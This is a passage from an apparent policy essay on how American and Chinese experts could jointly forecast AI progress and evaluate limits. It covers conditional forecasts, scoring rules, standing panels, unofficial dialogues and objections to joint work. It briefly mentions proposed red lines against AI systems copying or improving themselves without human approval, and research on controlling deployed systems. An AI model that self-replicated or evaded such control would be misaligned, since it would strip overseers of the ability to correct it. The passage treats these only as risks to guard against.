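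The teams start 25 points apart, entirely because of the top row. When they compare reasons, the Americans explain that governments would be more likely to agree to a limit if AI progress had alarmed them. They had initially given fast and slow research equal chances, and thought governments would adopt a limit with 80% probability in the fast case and 20% in the slow one. Learning that governments had adopted a limit would therefore raise the Americans' estimate for the fast case from 50% to 80%. The Chinese team had imagined a limit adopted for unrelated reasons. Once the wording specifies unrelated reasons, the American figure drops to 45%.

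Most of the disagreement was about what the question meant. The remaining ten-point gap comes from different estimates of how much AI speeds up research, which evaluators inside companies could measure. If the teams also forecast the case with no limit, and the Americans put it at 80% and the Chinese at 75%, they would agree fairly closely that a limit lowers the chance by 35 to 40 points. Two governments that had expected to disagree about what a limit would achieve might find this more useful than agreement on the date of some milestone.

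At the end of 2027 the teams check whether any developer exceeded 10²⁶. If one did, they cancel the question. If none did and the best model completed 112 tasks, the answer is yes. A common scoring rule squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, so the Americans' penalty is 0.55², or 0.30, and the Chinese team's is 0.65², or 0.42. One result proves little, since events with a 35% chance happen about a third of the time. The teams would need dozens of questions before either could claim better judgment.

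The table is based on a small Bayesian network, a diagram of events in which the probability of each depends on the ones before it. Jackson and colleagues note that such networks make assumptions explicit and let experts update them with test results and incidents, but that experts struggle to supply well-calibrated numbers. Because both teams in this example agreed on the 70% and 20%, they could both be wrong about those numbers and never notice.

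The greatest weakness of conditional forecasts is that only the forecast whose condition is met can be compared with what happens. If governments adopt the limit, nobody will learn whether 80% was a good forecast for a world without it, so nobody can directly check the estimate of the limit's effect. Climate scientists have the same difficulty, but they can test their models against physical laws and past climates.

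### Standing panels and unofficial dialogues

A standing panel with the same members from both countries could answer such questions every few months. Governments would then have a record of who had been right, and would know whom to call when a surprising model appeared. Existing international AI assessments mainly review evidence. Bommasani distinguishes this from forming a consensus, which requires experts to meet repeatedly, argue and record any dissent. In 2025, Bommasani proposed that NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, take on the work of forming a consensus. NeurIPS attracts thousands of researchers, but some cannot get visas, and the conference depends heavily on money from AI companies.

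Scientists can also meet without their governments. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought senior Chinese and Western researchers together since October 2023. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, they proposed red lines for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval or help people build weapons of mass destruction. The Singapore Consensus of May 2025 came from a larger meeting, whose contributors included researchers from American and Chinese institutions and leading AI companies. It sets research priorities for assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them once they are in use. It also identifies work that competitors could share because all of them would benefit.

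Participants in such meetings can prepare proposals before their governments are ready to discuss them. Scientists used unofficial contacts to install American seismometers in Kazakhstan two years before the official experiment, but they had help from Evgeny Velikhov, who could speak directly to Gorbachev.

Participants also choose to attend, so a dialogue may attract mainly researchers who already worry about losing control of AI. Agreement between its American and Chinese members would then be weak evidence to a skeptical official. Organizers could invite more doubters and publish their views. Any joint statement would probably be weaker, but officials who share those doubts would have more reason to read it.

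### Objections to joint work

The most obvious objection is that rivals will learn each other's secrets. Inspectors can limit this risk for finished models, because testers can question a model without seeing its weights or training methods, and only a single score need be released. Rivals still learn something from a score. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's figures gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought shared safety measures more urgent. Forecasts of the next model depend on unpublished research, and nobody has found a way to let a rival state check that evidence without also learning from it.

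Governments and companies may also lie. Joint testing of a model that both sides can run leaves little room for this, and auditors can retrain a model they suspect to see whether its developer has hidden some ability. Scoring rules punish dishonest forecasts only after the result is known, so a government that gains a better treaty by predicting slow progress will accept a bad score years later. This problem has no good solution for forecasts that reach well beyond the negotiations. Testing declared models also cannot reveal a model that a government keeps secret.

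Two teams may agree only because they share data or methods, as was partly the case for nuclear winter. If two independent tests each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability, both will miss it only 4% of the time, but if both teams rely on the same flawed set of tasks, the chance stays at 20%. AI adds a new source of shared error, because both teams may use the same model to grade answers or help with forecasts. They can largely avoid this by using different tools, sealing their results, and changing shared assumptions one at a time to see which matter. This costs more, and it cannot help where both sides depend on the same few published studies.

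Governments or companies could capture the process by choosing its members or paying for it. Publishing each expert's estimate and sources of income would let readers see whether estimates vary with employer or nationality. But an expert who fears punishment at home needs anonymity, which would hide that pattern. A panel could publish anonymous forecasts and have a small multinational group check members' interests privately, though outsiders would have to trust the group. Company proposals also deserve suspicion, but the recent ones do not look especially self-serving. McCandlish expects the lower compute threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, and on Anthropic's own index its models are already ahead of OpenAI's released ones.

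The hardest objection is that a joint forecast could speed up a race by revealing that the gap between the rivals is closing. A leader that learns it is four months ahead, not a year, may cut back on safety work, while its rival sees that catching up is possible. Reporting only the best result from either country, as in the programming question, would not always hide the gap. If the American government knows that its best model completed 96 tasks and the panel reports 112, it can work out that a Chinese model is ahead.

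The best available reply is for the two governments to agree on the consequences before measuring anything. They could promise that once any model completes half of the tasks, both will stop training stronger ones until they have met a safety milestone. Neither would know which of them the promise would hurt more, so both might sign. This works only while both are unsure who is ahead. A government confident of its lead would see the promise as giving that lead away, and would not sign however the joint forecast was designed.
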